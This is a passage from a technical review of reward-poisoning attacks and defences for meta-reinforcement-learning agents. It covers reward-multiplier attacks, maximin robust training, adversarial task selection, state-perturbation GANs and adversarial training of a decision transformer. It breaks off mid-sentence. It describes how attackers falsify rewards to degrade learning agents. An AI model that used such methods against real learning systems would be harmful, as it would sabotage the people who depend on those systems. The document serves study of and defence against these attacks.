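An attacker that starts at δ = 1 and tries to lower f will reduce δ past zero and keep going. f then falls without limit, but for negative δ the return after the attack never drops below −0.80. The most harmful multiplier in the table is 2. With a doubled step, the agent solves the second task perfectly from any starting point, so it moves its meta policy all the way to the first task's optimum and gets perfect returns during training. When the step returns to its normal length after the attack, the agent gets only halfway to the second task's optimum. An attacker that minimises f would never choose δ = 2, because f is at its maximum there.

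Real tasks may not behave like this one, and lowering f may usually lower L as well. Whether it does has to be determined from the tests.

Proposition 1's reasoning also limits what a mild attack can do. If the agent finds the best meta policy under attack, two applications of the inequality (one at that policy and one at the best clean policy) give

$$\max_\theta L(\theta) - L\big(\theta^*(\delta)\big) \;\le\; 2C\,|\delta - 1|$$

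A multiplier close to 1 can then cause a large loss only if C is large.

### Waiting for the agent, or moving with it

The attacker can solve the minimax problem while the agent trains only if the agent is near its best reply to the current δ. Otherwise, the derivative of f describes an agent that is still changing for reasons other than δ. Li and colleagues give two ways to meet this condition.

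In the Intermittent Attack, the attacker holds δ fixed over many agent updates, changes it once when the meta policy has nearly settled, then repeats the process. In the Persistent Attack, the attacker changes δ throughout training but takes much smaller steps than the agent, so the agent can keep tracking its best reply as δ changes. Reversing the step sizes gives the robust training that Li and colleagues also propose. The intermittent scheme gives the attacker a cleaner signal for each change but allows few changes, while the persistent scheme doesn't require judging when the agent has settled.

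For both schemes Li and colleagues prove that the attacker arrives, after a limited number of iterations, at a point where neither side can gain much from a small change. With a tolerance κ, and away from the edges of Δ, this means

$$\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial \delta}\right| \le \kappa \quad \text{and} \quad \|\nabla_\theta f\| \le \kappa$$

The number of iterations is O(κ⁻²), so a tolerance ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many iterations.

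The proofs assume that the agent's side of the problem is well behaved. One assumption is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. In words, the agent's objective may bend in complicated ways, but wherever the agent falls short of the best possible value, the slope is steep enough to show it, and so there are no lesser peaks or plateaus to get stuck on. As a formula, for some μ > 0,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\nabla_\theta f(\delta, \theta)\|^2 \;\ge\; \mu\left( \max_{\theta'} f(\delta, \theta') - f(\delta, \theta) \right)$$

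The function −x² − 3 sin² x satisfies the PL condition although it is not concave. Under this condition, with exact gradients and small enough steps, the agent's remaining shortfall shrinks by at least a constant factor with every update. This suits the intermittent scheme because the number of updates the attacker has to wait grows only logarithmically with the accuracy it wants.

The second assumption, the restricted secant inequality, concerns direction. The gradient must point sufficiently towards the nearest best meta policy θ*:

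$$\nabla_\theta f(\delta, \theta) \cdot (\theta^* - \theta) \;\ge\; \mu\, \|\theta^* - \theta\|^2$$

For smooth functions, this condition is stronger than PL. A small enough step brings the agent closer to θ* itself, which is useful when δ keeps changing and the agent has to track a drifting target.

Neither condition is likely to hold across all of a neural network's parameters, since its objective can have suboptimal local maxima. The theorems are better read as describing how the schemes behave once the agent's parameters are in a favourable region.

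Li and colleagues call the point that the attacker reaches an optimal sampling attack, but "optimal" is too strong even if the assumptions hold. In the example above, δ = 2 with θ = 1 satisfies both stationarity conditions, yet it is where the attacker does worst on f. An attacker moving downhill would be unlikely to stay there, but stationarity does not rule it out. Even if the attacker did reach a minimum of f, we could conclude nothing definite about L.

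### The damage in two simulated tasks

Li and colleagues tested the attacks on two standard problems. In 2D navigation, a point moves across a plane towards a goal. In half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner has to reach a target speed. The goal's position and the target speed differ from task to task, and the agent cannot observe them directly, so it has to work them out from its rewards. Returns are negative in both problems, and closer to zero is better.

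| Task | Return without attack in training | Return after an attack in training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D navigation | −10.92 | −298.77 | 287.85 |
| Half-cheetah | −63.41 | −101.13 | 37.72 |

The navigation agent's performance collapses, with a return 27 times as negative as before, even though the agent adapts from true rewards in the test. The half-cheetah agent does about 60 per cent worse. That is a substantial loss, but it doesn't show whether the agent still learns something useful from its first few episodes.

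These numbers come from 10 test seeds for a single meta policy. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, so the spread across test seeds shows how much one finished meta policy's results vary between tests, not how much they would vary if the agent went through meta-training again. The example commands in *Attack MetaRL*, Li, Lei and Zhu's code for the paper, likewise train with one seed and then test on 10 batches of 20 tasks. This limitation matters a good deal for half-cheetah but hardly at all for navigation, where ordinary luck in training is unlikely to explain a return 27 times as negative.

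### How minor is the effort?

Li and colleagues conclude that an attacker can significantly degrade learning with little effort. The final values of δ support this in one task and contradict it in the other.

In 2D navigation, the multiplier δ ended at −39.56, so a reward of −0.5 appears to the agent as +19.78. Under the inner attack, the adaptation step goes in the wrong direction and is almost 40 times its proper length. The minimax objective favours such extreme values because ever more negative multipliers can keep lowering f. Li and colleagues give no numerical size for Δ, so it is unclear what budget, if any, limited the attacker.

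The attack also takes little effort in other ways. The attacker controls a single number, needs no simulator of its own, and learns from data that the agent collects anyway. But the attack falsifies every reward in the batches it alters, which would be ε = 1 under the ε-contamination model.

In half-cheetah, δ ended at 0.98. A reward of −0.5 appears as −0.49, and the inner step is 2 per cent too short. It is hard to see how such a minor change could lower the agent's score by 38 points. By the inequality above, an agent that had found its best reply to δ = 0.98 could lose at most 0.04C, so a loss of this size would require C to be at least 943. The same constant limits the effect of removing the adaptation step (δ = 0), so a C that large would allow a single adaptation step to be worth 943 points in a task where the clean agent scores −63. A worst-case constant could be that large, so the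 bound does not rule out the result. However, the half-cheetah damage does not track the final δ across attacks, which suggests that the final value does not explain the damage.

Perhaps δ moved far from 1 during training and then came back. The meta policy depends on every update, so an early period with a negative δ could have done damage from which the network never recovered. The attack would then be real, but its size would be the largest or average |δ − 1| over training, and 0.98 would be a very poor measure of it.

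Another possible explanation is chance. Two training runs with slightly different rewards can end at different peaks of the objective, one much lower than the other, but so can two runs that differ only in their random seed. With only one meta policy per condition, the effect of the attack can't be distinguished from variation between seeds.

The attack's effect could also depend on how the policy gradient is implemented. Many policy-gradient programs replace the return R^h with an advantage, which is how much better an action did than expected, and then standardise the advantages in each batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation σ. *CS234 Assignment 3*, from a Stanford reinforcement learning course, notes that this rescaling effectively changes the learning rate by a factor of 1/σ. If an attacker multiplies all the rewards by a positive δ, and the estimate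 of what to expect scales with them, then σ scales by the same factor and the two cancel. In such a program, δ = 0.98 would have no effect on the adaptation step, and δ = −39.56 would have the same effect as δ = −1. The attack would only determine whether the agent's learning is reversed, so the size of δ would be meaningless as a measure of effort.

A modest number of extra training runs could distinguish these explanations. Training several half-cheetah agents with δ fixed at 0.98, and several with no attack, would show whether a 2 per cent change has an effect larger than the usual variation between seeds. Training agents with new seeds on the sequence of δ recorded in the original attack would show whether the way δ changed over time caused the damage. Until someone runs these experiments, the half-cheetah result is only weak evidence that a multiplier close to 1 can ruin a meta policy,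 though the navigation result is good evidence that a very large and reversed one can.

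## Robust training by making the learner slower than the attacker

Li and colleagues also propose a defence that swaps the step sizes of the agent and the attacker. In the Persistent Attack, the agent updates its meta policy θ with a step size of 0.1, while the attacker updates the multiplier δ with a step size of 0.01. In robust training, the agent uses 0.01 and the attacker uses 0.1.

The swap is meant to change who leads. In the attack, the fast agent keeps replying to a slow attacker. After the swap the attacker does the replying, so the agent becomes the Stackelberg leader and works on the maximin problem

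$$\max_{\theta}\; \min_{\delta \in \Delta}\; f(\delta, \theta)$$

where f is, as before, the average return of the adapted policies when the attacker multiplies the first batch of rewards by δ.

This reading fits the inner attack, which leaves the second batch of rewards true. Under the combined attack the second batch is also false, so a negative δ makes the agent move down f instead of up, and the agent then isn't solving the maximin problem at any learning speed.

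### The scores after robust training

The table compares robust training with clean meta-training. It gives both scores where Li and colleagues report two for a setting. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Setting | Clean meta-training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| 2D navigation, one adaptation step | −10.92 | −11.50 and −11.34 |
| 2D navigation, two adaptation steps | −6.41 | −33.67 and −26.26 |
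| Half-cheetah, inner attack | −63.41 | −63.26 and −75.09 |
| Half-cheetah, combined attack | −63.41 | No success |

The first row shows the defence's best result. The navigation agent's return fell to about −299 without the defence and came within 0.6 of the clean score with it.

The second row is much less encouraging. The clean agent does better with two adaptation steps than with one, as expected, because it has seen more of the task. The robust agents do 15 to 22 points worse with two steps than with one, and their returns are four to five times as negative as the clean agent's. Robust training has preserved performance after one adaptation step, but a second step no longer helps.

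In half-cheetah, one of the two scores under the inner attack matches the clean score and the other is 12 points lower. But if an unlucky training run partly caused the undefended agent's poor score, part of the recovery may be due to a luckier run.

Li and colleagues call the method a "heuristic" and note in a footnote that not every run succeeded. The table therefore shows what robust training can achieve when it works, but a defender would also need to know how often it works. The reported spread doesn't measure this, since it again covers only test seeds.

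### What theory says about slow and fast players

Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, analyse the general version of this procedure. One player moves x downhill on a function f(x, y) while the other moves y uphill. With equal step sizes, the two may circle each other forever or drift apart. Lin and colleagues prove that if x moves slowly enough, the procedure reaches a point where

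$$\Phi(x) = \max_y f(x, y)$$

is nearly flat. The slow player has then approximately solved its own problem, at least locally, against an opponent who replies as well as possible.

The proof shows that y stays close to its best reply when x moves slowly. If f is strongly concave in y, with curvature at least μ, and its gradient changes at a rate of at most ℓ, then the best reply moves at most ℓ/μ times as far as x does. The ratio between the two step sizes has to be of order (ℓ/μ)². Leaving constants aside, the ratio of 10 that Li and colleagues use would suit a problem with ℓ/μ of about 3, which is very mild for a neural network. If f is concave in y without any minimum curvature, the required ratio grows with the inverse fourth power of the tolerance, so a tolerance ten times smaller needs a ratio ten thousand times larger.

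The guarantee has two further limits. It covers a point drawn at random from the whole run, not necessarily the last one, and it covers only the slow player, so the fast one may still be changing a lot. The second limit hardly matters to a defender, because the slow player is the agent and the defender doesn't need the attacker after training.

Training a slow learner against a fast attacker has worked in image classification. Lin and colleagues trained classifiers with a step size of 0.00005 against an attacker that altered the images with a step size of 0.001. On three datasets, this outperformed a scheme with equal step sizes in which the attacker took 20 steps for each step of the classifier. However, the attacker's objective included a penalty proportional to the square of its changes, and a large enough penalty makes the attacker's problem strongly concave. The attacker that multiplies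 rewards has no such penalty.

Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, do not assume concavity, but their result is only local. They study whether players who start near a point where both players' gradients are zero will converge to it. If the follower's step size is τ times the leader's, then (apart from degenerate cases) the point is stable for all sufficiently large τ exactly when it is a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium. The necessary ratio is finite but depends on the point. In one of their examples, the equilibrium is unstable at equal step sizes and stable at every ratio above 2. Other problems may need a ratio far above 10.

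They also prove that a strict local Nash equilibrium is stable at every ratio of step sizes, whichever player is faster. If training can settle at such an equilibrium, swapping the step sizes need not change the outcome.

Later work also makes the leader learn more slowly than the follower. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the follower the larger step size to solve a maximin problem over two policies, whose objective is concave for the leader and convex for the follower. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states a stricter condition for the follower to keep up, requiring both step sizes to shrink during training and the ratio of the leader's to the follower's to approach zero. In robust training for meta RL, the leader's step size is one tenth of the follower's.

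### Why the attack's theorems do not cover the defence

Each of these results requires the fast player's problem to be well behaved, because that player has to keep finding its best reply. In the Persistent Attack the fast player is the agent, so Li and colleagues make their assumptions (the PL condition and the restricted secant inequality) about f as a function of θ. In robust training the fast player is the attacker, so the corresponding theorem would need similar assumptions about f as a function of δ, which Li and colleagues don't make. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (2026) still assumes the PL condition for the inner player.

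Lin and colleagues describe a case in which one can swap the step sizes. For functions that are convex in one player's variable and concave in the other's, they suggest running the procedure twice, with a different slow player each time, and combining the two results into an approximate Nash equilibrium. The order of play doesn't affect the value for these functions anyway.

In meta RL, an attacker that moves downhill will probably have trouble finding and tracking the worst multiplier. For a good meta policy, the correct adaptation step is about the right length, so shorter and longer steps both lower the return, and f peaks near δ = 1. An attacker that starts near the peak may easily move to the less harmful side and stay there. If the two ends of Δ are about equally harmful, a tiny change in θ can also make the worst multiplier jump from one end to the other, instead of moving slowly enough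 for the attacker to track.

*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes a more careful scheme, in which the follower takes T steps before each step of the leader. People rarely use it because each update of the leader takes T + 1 gradient steps. More steps also wouldn't help an attacker on the wrong side of the peak. Since δ is a single number, a defender who simulates the attacker could instead estimate f at, say, 20 values of δ across the range and train against the worst. This would require more simulated episodes, but it would remove most of the doubt about whether the attacker has found its best reply.

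### A guaranteed minimum

Suppose that robust training does find the maximin meta policy, θ_R. If Δ contains δ = 1, the attacker has the option of leaving the rewards alone, and the agent's return in that case can't be lower than its return in the worst case:

$$L(\theta_R) = f(1, \theta_R) \;\ge\; \min_{\delta \in \Delta} f(\delta, \theta_R) = \max_\theta \min_{\delta \in \Delta} f(\delta, \theta)$$

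The return with true rewards is therefore at least the maximin value. This guarantee holds without assumptions about the shape of f, but it can be weak.

The following example is invented to show how weak. The policy is a single number θ, and there are two equally likely tasks with returns

$$J(\theta) = -\tfrac{1}{2}k(\theta - c)^2, \qquad (k, c) = (1, 0) \text{ and } (4, 1)$$

The adaptation step size is α = 0.25, the agent uses exact gradients, and Δ runs from −1 to 1. An adaptation step multiplies the agent's distance from a task's optimum by 1 − αkδ, so

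$$f(\delta, \theta) = -\tfrac{1}{4}\left[ \left(1 - \tfrac{\delta}{4}\right)^2 \theta^2 + 4(1 - \delta)^2 (\theta - 1)^2 \right]$$

**Clean training.** When δ = 1, one step takes the agent from any starting point to the second task's optimum, so the second term is zero. The agent can therefore start at the first task's optimum, θ = 0, and solve both tasks perfectly, which gives L = 0.

**Training under attack.** Both squared factors grow as δ falls, so δ = −1 does the most harm whatever θ is. Adaptation now moves the agent away from the optimum, doubling its distance in the second task and adding a quarter to it in the first. The agent's best reply is

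$$\theta = \frac{16}{16 + 1.5625} \approx 0.911$$

and f is about −0.356. When the rewards are true again, the agent still solves the second task perfectly, but in the first it covers only a quarter of the distance it needs to. This gives L ≈ −0.117.

If the agent commits first, the attacker still responds to every θ with δ = −1. The agent therefore faces the same problem as before and chooses the same θ ≈ 0.911, which gives the same L ≈ −0.117.

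The pair δ = −1 and θ ≈ 0.911 is a saddle point, so the order of play makes no difference, and robust training returns the same meta policy that the attack produces. The guarantee holds because −0.117 is above −0.356, but it also holds for the undefended agent.

Widening Δ makes the guarantee even weaker. If δ can go down to −39.56, the value it reached in the navigation attack, the maximin value falls to about −29, although L only falls to −0.136. A guaranteed return of −29 is almost uninformative about an agent that actually loses 0.136. The size of Δ in the tests by Li and colleagues is unknown, so nobody can calculate the guarantee for those tests.

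The example also violates the PL condition for the attacker. At θ = 0 and δ = 1, the slope of f in δ is zero, so an attacker that follows the gradient stays there, even though moving to δ = −1 would lower f from 0 to −4. Adding a penalty of ½λ(δ − 1)² to the attacker's problem, with λ above 2, would make it strongly convex for every θ between 0 and 1. But the attacker's best reply to the clean meta policy would then be to leave the rewards alone, so in this example the theory applies only once the attacker is harmless.

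### When the order of play matters

Other choices of α and Δ give games without a saddle point, where it matters who leads. The table uses the same two tasks, and the best possible L is 0 in every row.

| α | Δ | θ if the attacker leads | L | θ if the agent leads | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1 to 1 | 0.911 | −0.117 | 0.911 | −0.117 |
| 0.25 | 0 to 4 | 0.800 | −0.090 | 0.850 | −0.102 |
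| 1 | 0 to 1.85 | 0.800 | −0.360 | 0.960 | −0.014 |

When the attacker leads in the second or third row, it chooses δ = 0, which stops adaptation, and the agent settles on a compromise between the two tasks. When the agent leads, it must also guard against the largest multiplier, which would make it overshoot badly in the steeper second task, so it moves closer to that task's optimum at θ = 1. In the third row, this brings it close to the clean meta policy, which happens to be θ = 1 when α = 1, and it recovers nearly all the lost performance. In the second row, the clean meta policy is θ = 0, so the agent moves further from it and does slightly worse than without the defence.

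Having the learner lead can therefore restore the clean return, leave it unchanged or lower it. The order of play does not by itself explain the recovery from −299 to about −11 in navigation, which must also depend on the shape of the navigation tasks or on something else that the swap changed. The attack is evidence against the order of play as the cause, because it drove the multiplier δ far below zero. If more negative multipliers always hurt every meta policy more, the attacker has the same best choice whoever leads, as in the first row.

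### What else the swap changes

The swap also makes the agent's steps ten times smaller. In the first example, an agent that replies perfectly to δ = −39.56 loses only 0.136 after the attack, so an extreme multiplier need not be catastrophic for an agent that settles on its best reply. The navigation agent may instead have collapsed because it made large updates based on very distorted data. If so, smaller steps would have prevented the collapse regardless of which player led. They could also explain the poor scores with two adaptation steps, if the slower agent hadn't finished learning.

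Li and colleagues do not report the obvious control, an agent with a step size of 0.01 and no attacker. If this agent also scored around −30 with two adaptation steps, slow learning would explain the gap to the clean agent. A second control would keep the agent at 0.01 and slow the attacker to 0.001, so that the attacker still leads by the original ratio of ten to one. If that agent also recovered, its small steps would be protecting it, and the order of play would not matter. Both controls need several training seeds, with failed runs included in the average.

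No one appears to have published a replication of the defence or a later method that builds on it. The instructions for Li and colleagues' released code give commands for clean training and the two attacks but not for robust training, so anyone repeating it would have to set up those runs themselves.

The method is also difficult to apply in practice, because an agent can reduce its own step size but can't make a real attacker increase its step size to 0.1. An attacker that responds by slowing down to 0.001 becomes the leader again. The defender can fix both step sizes only by simulating the attacker, but then it has access to the true rewards. If only the return with true rewards matters, the defender should train on those rewards, since clean training maximises L directly.

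Training against a simulated attacker makes more sense as preparation for false rewards at test time. The maximin meta policy has the highest worst-case return if an attacker multiplies the rewards during adaptation to a new task. In the first example, an attack with δ = −1 would reduce the clean meta policy's return from 0 to −4, but the maximin policy's return only from −0.117 to −0.356. For anyone who expects an attack, that protection would be worth the slightly lower return without one, but Li and colleagues tested their agents only on true rewards.

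## Meta-training against the hardest task

Other researchers have trained meta-RL agents against an adversary that does not corrupt the rewards. In most of this work, the adversary chooses the task, so that the agent practises the tasks it does worst on. *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2020) presented its variant of MAML as the first meta-learning procedure to optimise for the worst task. Such training does not necessarily help against corrupted rewards.

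### An adversary that chooses the reward function

*Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdMRL, an early minimax method for meta RL. Its tasks share the same dynamics (the way actions change the state) and differ only in the reward function r_ψ, where ψ is a short list of numbers. For a simulated ant, ψ could be the velocity at which it should run. The agent knows the formula for r_ψ and the value of ψ, so it doesn't have to work out the task from its rewards. During meta-training, it learns a model of the dynamics, with parameters φ. For each new task, it trains a policy inside this model and then uses that policy in the real environment.

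The adversary looks for the task with the largest sub-optimality gap, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own:

$$G(\phi, \psi) = \max_\theta J_\psi(\theta) - J_\psi(\hat\theta), \qquad \hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \hat J_{\phi,\psi}(\theta)$$

Here J_ψ(θ) is the true return of policy θ in task ψ, and Ĵ is the return that the learned model predicts. The complete problem is

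$$\min_\phi\; \max_\psi\; G(\phi, \psi)$$

The learner commits first, as in the maximin problem for a defender, but the signs are reversed because G is a loss. The gap is a better guide than the raw return because some tasks offer less reward than others. If the agent earns 90 out of a possible 100 in one task and 15 out of 20 in another, its return is lower in the second task, but the first leaves more room for improvement.

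Training alternates between the model and the task:

1. Train a new policy on task ψ inside the current model. This gives θ̂.
2. Collect real data in the same task, and keep improving the model and the policy until the policy is nearly optimal. This gives θ*.
3. Estimate how G changes with ψ, take one step in the direction that increases it, and return to step 1 with the new task.

The third step is the difficult one, because θ̂ comes out of a long training run that itself depends on ψ. By the chain rule,

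$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial \psi} = \frac{\partial J_\psi(\theta^*)}{\partial \psi} - \frac{\partial J_\psi(\hat\theta)}{\partial \psi} - \left(\frac{\partial \hat\theta}{\partial \psi}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta J_\psi(\hat\theta)$$

The agent can estimate the first two terms by running both policies and differentiating the rewards they collect. A shift in θ* adds nothing, since θ* is at a maximum. For the last term, the method uses the fact that θ̂ is at a peak of the model's predicted return. The slope there is zero, and it must still be zero at the new peak after ψ changes slightly. The implicit function theorem then gives

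$$\frac{\partial \hat\theta}{\partial \psi} = -\left(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta} \hat J\right)^{-1} \nabla^2_{\theta\psi} \hat J$$

The matrix to invert has a row for every policy parameter. AdMRL avoids building it by using the conjugate gradient method, which needs only the matrix's products with vectors. Most of the data for this calculation was already collected in step 2, so looking for a harder task requires almost no extra experience.

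Lin, Thomas and colleagues tested AdMRL on simulated robots with target velocities and heights, and on a half-cheetah whose ψ had 18 numbers. AdMRL trained on 10 or 20 tasks with 0.4 or 0.8 million real samples. MAML used 80 million samples, and PEARL, which infers a compact description of each task, used 2.5 million. AdMRL had higher average returns than both, even before collecting any data in the new task.

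That comparison is a poor measure of the adversary's contribution, because the learned model itself saves samples and AdMRL also receives the reward function, which MAML and PEARL do not. A fairer comparison keeps the model but draws the 20 training tasks at random. On a six-by-six grid of test tasks, the random versions fitted the centre of the range too closely and had large gaps at its edges, while AdMRL's worst gap was smaller. AdMRL's worst gap was also smaller when an ant trained on velocities between −3 and 3 in each direction had to reach velocities of up to 5. These results are reasonable evidence that choosing hard training tasks helps with unfamiliar tasks.

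It does not address false rewards. An agent that calculates its rewards from a known formula can ignore the observed ones. To deceive it, an attacker would have to supply the wrong ψ, and the agent would then optimise for the wrong goal. Lin, Thomas and colleagues suggest a future version that infers ψ in the new task, but this inference could expose the agent to false rewards again.

### Cheaper ways to find hard tasks

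More recent methods usually train on a group of hard tasks instead of the single worst one. They measure success by conditional value at risk (CVaR), where CVaR₀.₉ is the average return over the worst 10 per cent of tasks. Finding those tasks takes many trials, because the agent has to try each candidate to establish how hard it is.

*Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces most of these trials with predictions. Its method, MPTS, trains a small network on the results of earlier tasks to predict how badly the agent will do in new ones. It then selects tasks with a high predicted loss or high uncertainty. With MAML as the learner, CVaR₀.₉ returns were over 20 per cent better than with uniform sampling in every meta-RL test, and average returns were mostly similar.

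Concentrating too much on the hardest tasks can backfire. *Fast and Robust* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that MPTS collapsed in a walking task when it had eight candidates for each task it selected, because the selected tasks crowded into a narrow range and training neglected the rest. The paper's own method, PDTS, also favours variety within each group of tasks, which lets it choose from 64 candidates per selected task. The table gives average returns over the worst 5 per cent of tasks. All four methods build on PEARL, and RoML is an earlier method that also favours hard tasks.

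| Half-cheetah tasks | PEARL | RoML | MPTS | PDTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying body | 847 | 855 | 945 | 993 |
| Varying mass | 1118 | 1197 | 1209 | 1296 |

PDTS improves on PEARL by about 16 to 17 per cent. Its lead over MPTS is less certain, because each figure has a reported error of 26 to 45 points.

*Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2024) stays closer to the two-player game. The learner moves first, and the adversary responds by using a neural network to reshape the whole distribution of tasks. The adversary can move the distribution only a limited distance from the original. The resulting method, AR-MAML, did better than several MAML variants in two navigation problems, with four runs each.

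### A changed task and a false reward

In all these methods, the agent observes the true rewards even in a hard task, so it is right to adapt to them. Suppose that arm A of a bandit usually gave a reward of 0.8 in the training tasks and that arm B always gives 0.5. In a new task, the agent observes an average reward of 0.3 from arm A. Either the arm's true reward averages 0.3 in this task, or an attacker is subtracting 0.5 from each of its rewards.

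| | Arm A has changed | Arm A's rewards are false |
|---|---|---|
| Observed average of A | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| True average of A | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| True reward per pull after switching to B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True reward per pull after staying with A | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Switching gains 0.2 per pull if the task has changed and loses 0.3 if the rewards are false. The agent sees the same rewards either way, so it must use the same rule for both cases. If the probability of an attack is q, arm A is worth 0.3 + 0.5q on average, and staying with it is better only when q is above 0.4. Training on honest tasks, however hard, teaches the agent to behave as if q were zero.

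Preparing for a wider range of tasks can make an agent easier to deceive. For example, suppose an agent uses Bayes' rule to combine its training experience with new observations, and the reward noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. If arm A's average reward varied across the training tasks around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, five pulls averaging 0.3 lower the agent's estimate of A only to 0.62, and it stays with A. If the standard deviation across tasks was 0.5, the same pulls lower the estimate to 0.33, and the agent switches to B. The second agent is better prepared for a task in which A is truly bad, but an attacker can mislead it by corrupting fewer rewards. No one seems to have measured this trade-off for the task-selection methods above.

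The agent has a better chance if the attacker can falsify only some of the rewards. To produce the same average by falsifying a quarter of them, the attacker must subtract 2 each time. Three quarters of arm A's rewards are then around 0.8 and the rest around −1.2. An agent could learn to ignore the low group, but this would be a mistake in a task where arm A really does give occasional large losses. The agent therefore needs training in which the low rewards are false, which it can get from attackers who falsify rewards at test time, like those of Sasnauskas and colleagues.

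### False data that makes a task look hard

Task selection brings a further risk if someone falsifies rewards during meta-training, because the method may treat a corrupted task as a hard one. *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in supervised learning, where one model learns several tasks from labelled examples. Many training methods give more weight to tasks with high losses. If a task has wrong labels, its loss stays high however long the model trains, so these methods keep giving it weight that could go to tasks the model can still improve on.

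Their remedy is to weight tasks by excess risk, which is the loss minus the lowest loss the model could achieve. Suppose one task has a loss of 1.0, of which 0.9 comes from wrong labels, and another has a loss of 0.4 that training could remove entirely. Selection by loss would favour the first task, but its excess risk is only 0.1, so selection by excess risk favours the second, at 0.4. AdMRL's sub-optimality gap follows the same principle.

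Subtracting the best achievable result works for random errors but can fail when the corruption is consistent. If an attacker swaps the rewards of arms A and B throughout training, an agent that always pulls the worse arm appears to match the best achievable result. Wang, Xiao and colleagues treat resistance to label noise as a different kind of robustness from the one they optimise.

Wang, Lv and colleagues tested AR-MAML with noisy feedback during adaptation, but only on a regression problem. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the few example points from which the model had to learn a sine curve. The noise severely harmed AR-MAML on the original distribution of tasks, but it still had lower errors than most other methods. This is weak evidence about reward corruption because the noise was random rather than chosen to mislead.

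### An adversary that falsifies the state

Chen, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to reward corruption because their adversary gives the agent false information. They mention that attackers could manipulate either states or rewards, but their method changes only the states. (Its name, adMRL, differs from that of Lin, Thomas and colleagues' method only in one capital letter.)

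The adversary is a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Its generator takes the true state and produces a change to add to it, while a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell altered states from real ones. The generator's loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{adv}} + 0.8\,\mathcal L_{\text{GAN}} + 0.2\,\mathcal L_{\text{hinge}}$$

The first part falls as the adapted agent's return falls, and the second favours states that look real. The third penalises changes larger than 0.2, so the size limit is soft, like the budget B in the reward attacks of Sasnauskas and colleagues.

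Chen and colleagues first train a MAML agent normally, then fine-tune it with false states in both batches of data. The agent and the generator learn together. The second batch still has true rewards, so the agent can measure how much the false states harm it and change its meta policy to do better. The combined attack of Li and colleagues, by contrast, falsifies rewards in both batches.

In tests without an attack, the defended agent scored −12.50 in 2D navigation, almost the same as MAML's −12.18. The next table shows average returns (higher is better) when the GAN attacks the agent during testing. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a simpler attack that shifts every part of the state by the same amount, in whichever direction hurts the agent.

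| Environment | MAML | Random-noise training | FGSM training | GAN training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D navigation | −50.2 | −47.8 | −54.1 | −47.7 |
| Half-cheetah, direction | 50.3 | 24.3 | 0.03 | 53.4 |
| Half-cheetah, velocity | −30.8 | −30.9 | −31.4 | −30.2 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | −561 | −516 | −572 | −483 |
| Ant | −18.7 | −18.4 | −22.1 | −17.8 |

GAN training has the best score in every row, but most of the gains are small. In navigation, the attack lowers MAML's score by about 38 points, and the defence recovers only 2.5 of them. Training with random noise does almost as well there, so the learning adversary adds very little. The table doesn't report the spread across training runs, so the smaller differences are hard to trust. FGSM training often did worse than no defence, so a badly chosen adversary can spoil training.

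A strong defence against false states would not necessarily protect against false rewards. For example, an agent on a line might have a reward equal to minus its distance from a hidden goal. If an attacker adds 0.2 to every reading of its position, the agent places the goal 0.2 too far to the right, but it also believes that it is 0.2 further to the right than it is. The errors cancel, and it stops at the true goal. If the attacker instead falsifies the rewards so that the goal seems to be 0.2 further to the right, the agent's position readings are still correct and don't offset the error, so it stops 0.2 too far to the right.

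## Training a transformer against a population of attackers

AT-DPT, a method by Sasnauskas and colleagues, trains an agent on false rewards. It starts from a Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) and adds a second training stage, in which 200 attackers learn to mislead the agent while the agent learns to resist them.

### Pretraining on true rewards

The first stage is ordinary DPT training. For bandits, Lee and colleagues draw tasks with five arms, whose average rewards lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. They fill each history with pulls at random frequencies. If D_j is the first j entries of the history, s_q the query state and a* the best action, the objective is

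$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E} \sum_{j=1}^{n} -\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s_q, D_j)$$

The loss is zero when the network gives the best action a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. The sum includes both short and long histories, so the network's predictions start spread over several arms and narrow later.

DPT's labels stay correct even when the histories are poisoned. This gives it an advantage over Algorithm Distillation, an in-context method that trains a transformer to imitate the learning histories of an existing RL algorithm. Making Algorithm Distillation similarly robust would require histories in which some algorithm keeps improving under attack, and Sasnauskas and colleagues see no straightforward way to get them.

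### A round of adversarial training

A non-adaptive attacker in a five-armed bandit is a list of five numbers, φ. Whenever it falsifies a reward from arm i, it adds φᵢ. Training then goes as follows:

1. Draw 200 tasks and give each its own attacker.
2. Let the agent act for 500 steps in every task, under attack. Keep two records of each episode, one with the rewards that the agent observed (D†) and one with the true rewards (D̄).
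3. Update each attacker on D̄, so that the agent's true return falls.
4. Update the agent on D†, with the best action as the label.
5. Return to step 2 with the same tasks. The main bandit experiments use 20 rounds.

The agent never reads the record of true rewards. It gets information about them only through the labels, which come from an oracle with access to the best action in each task. The attacker needs the true rewards to produce false ones and to measure the damage.

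Each attacker maximises

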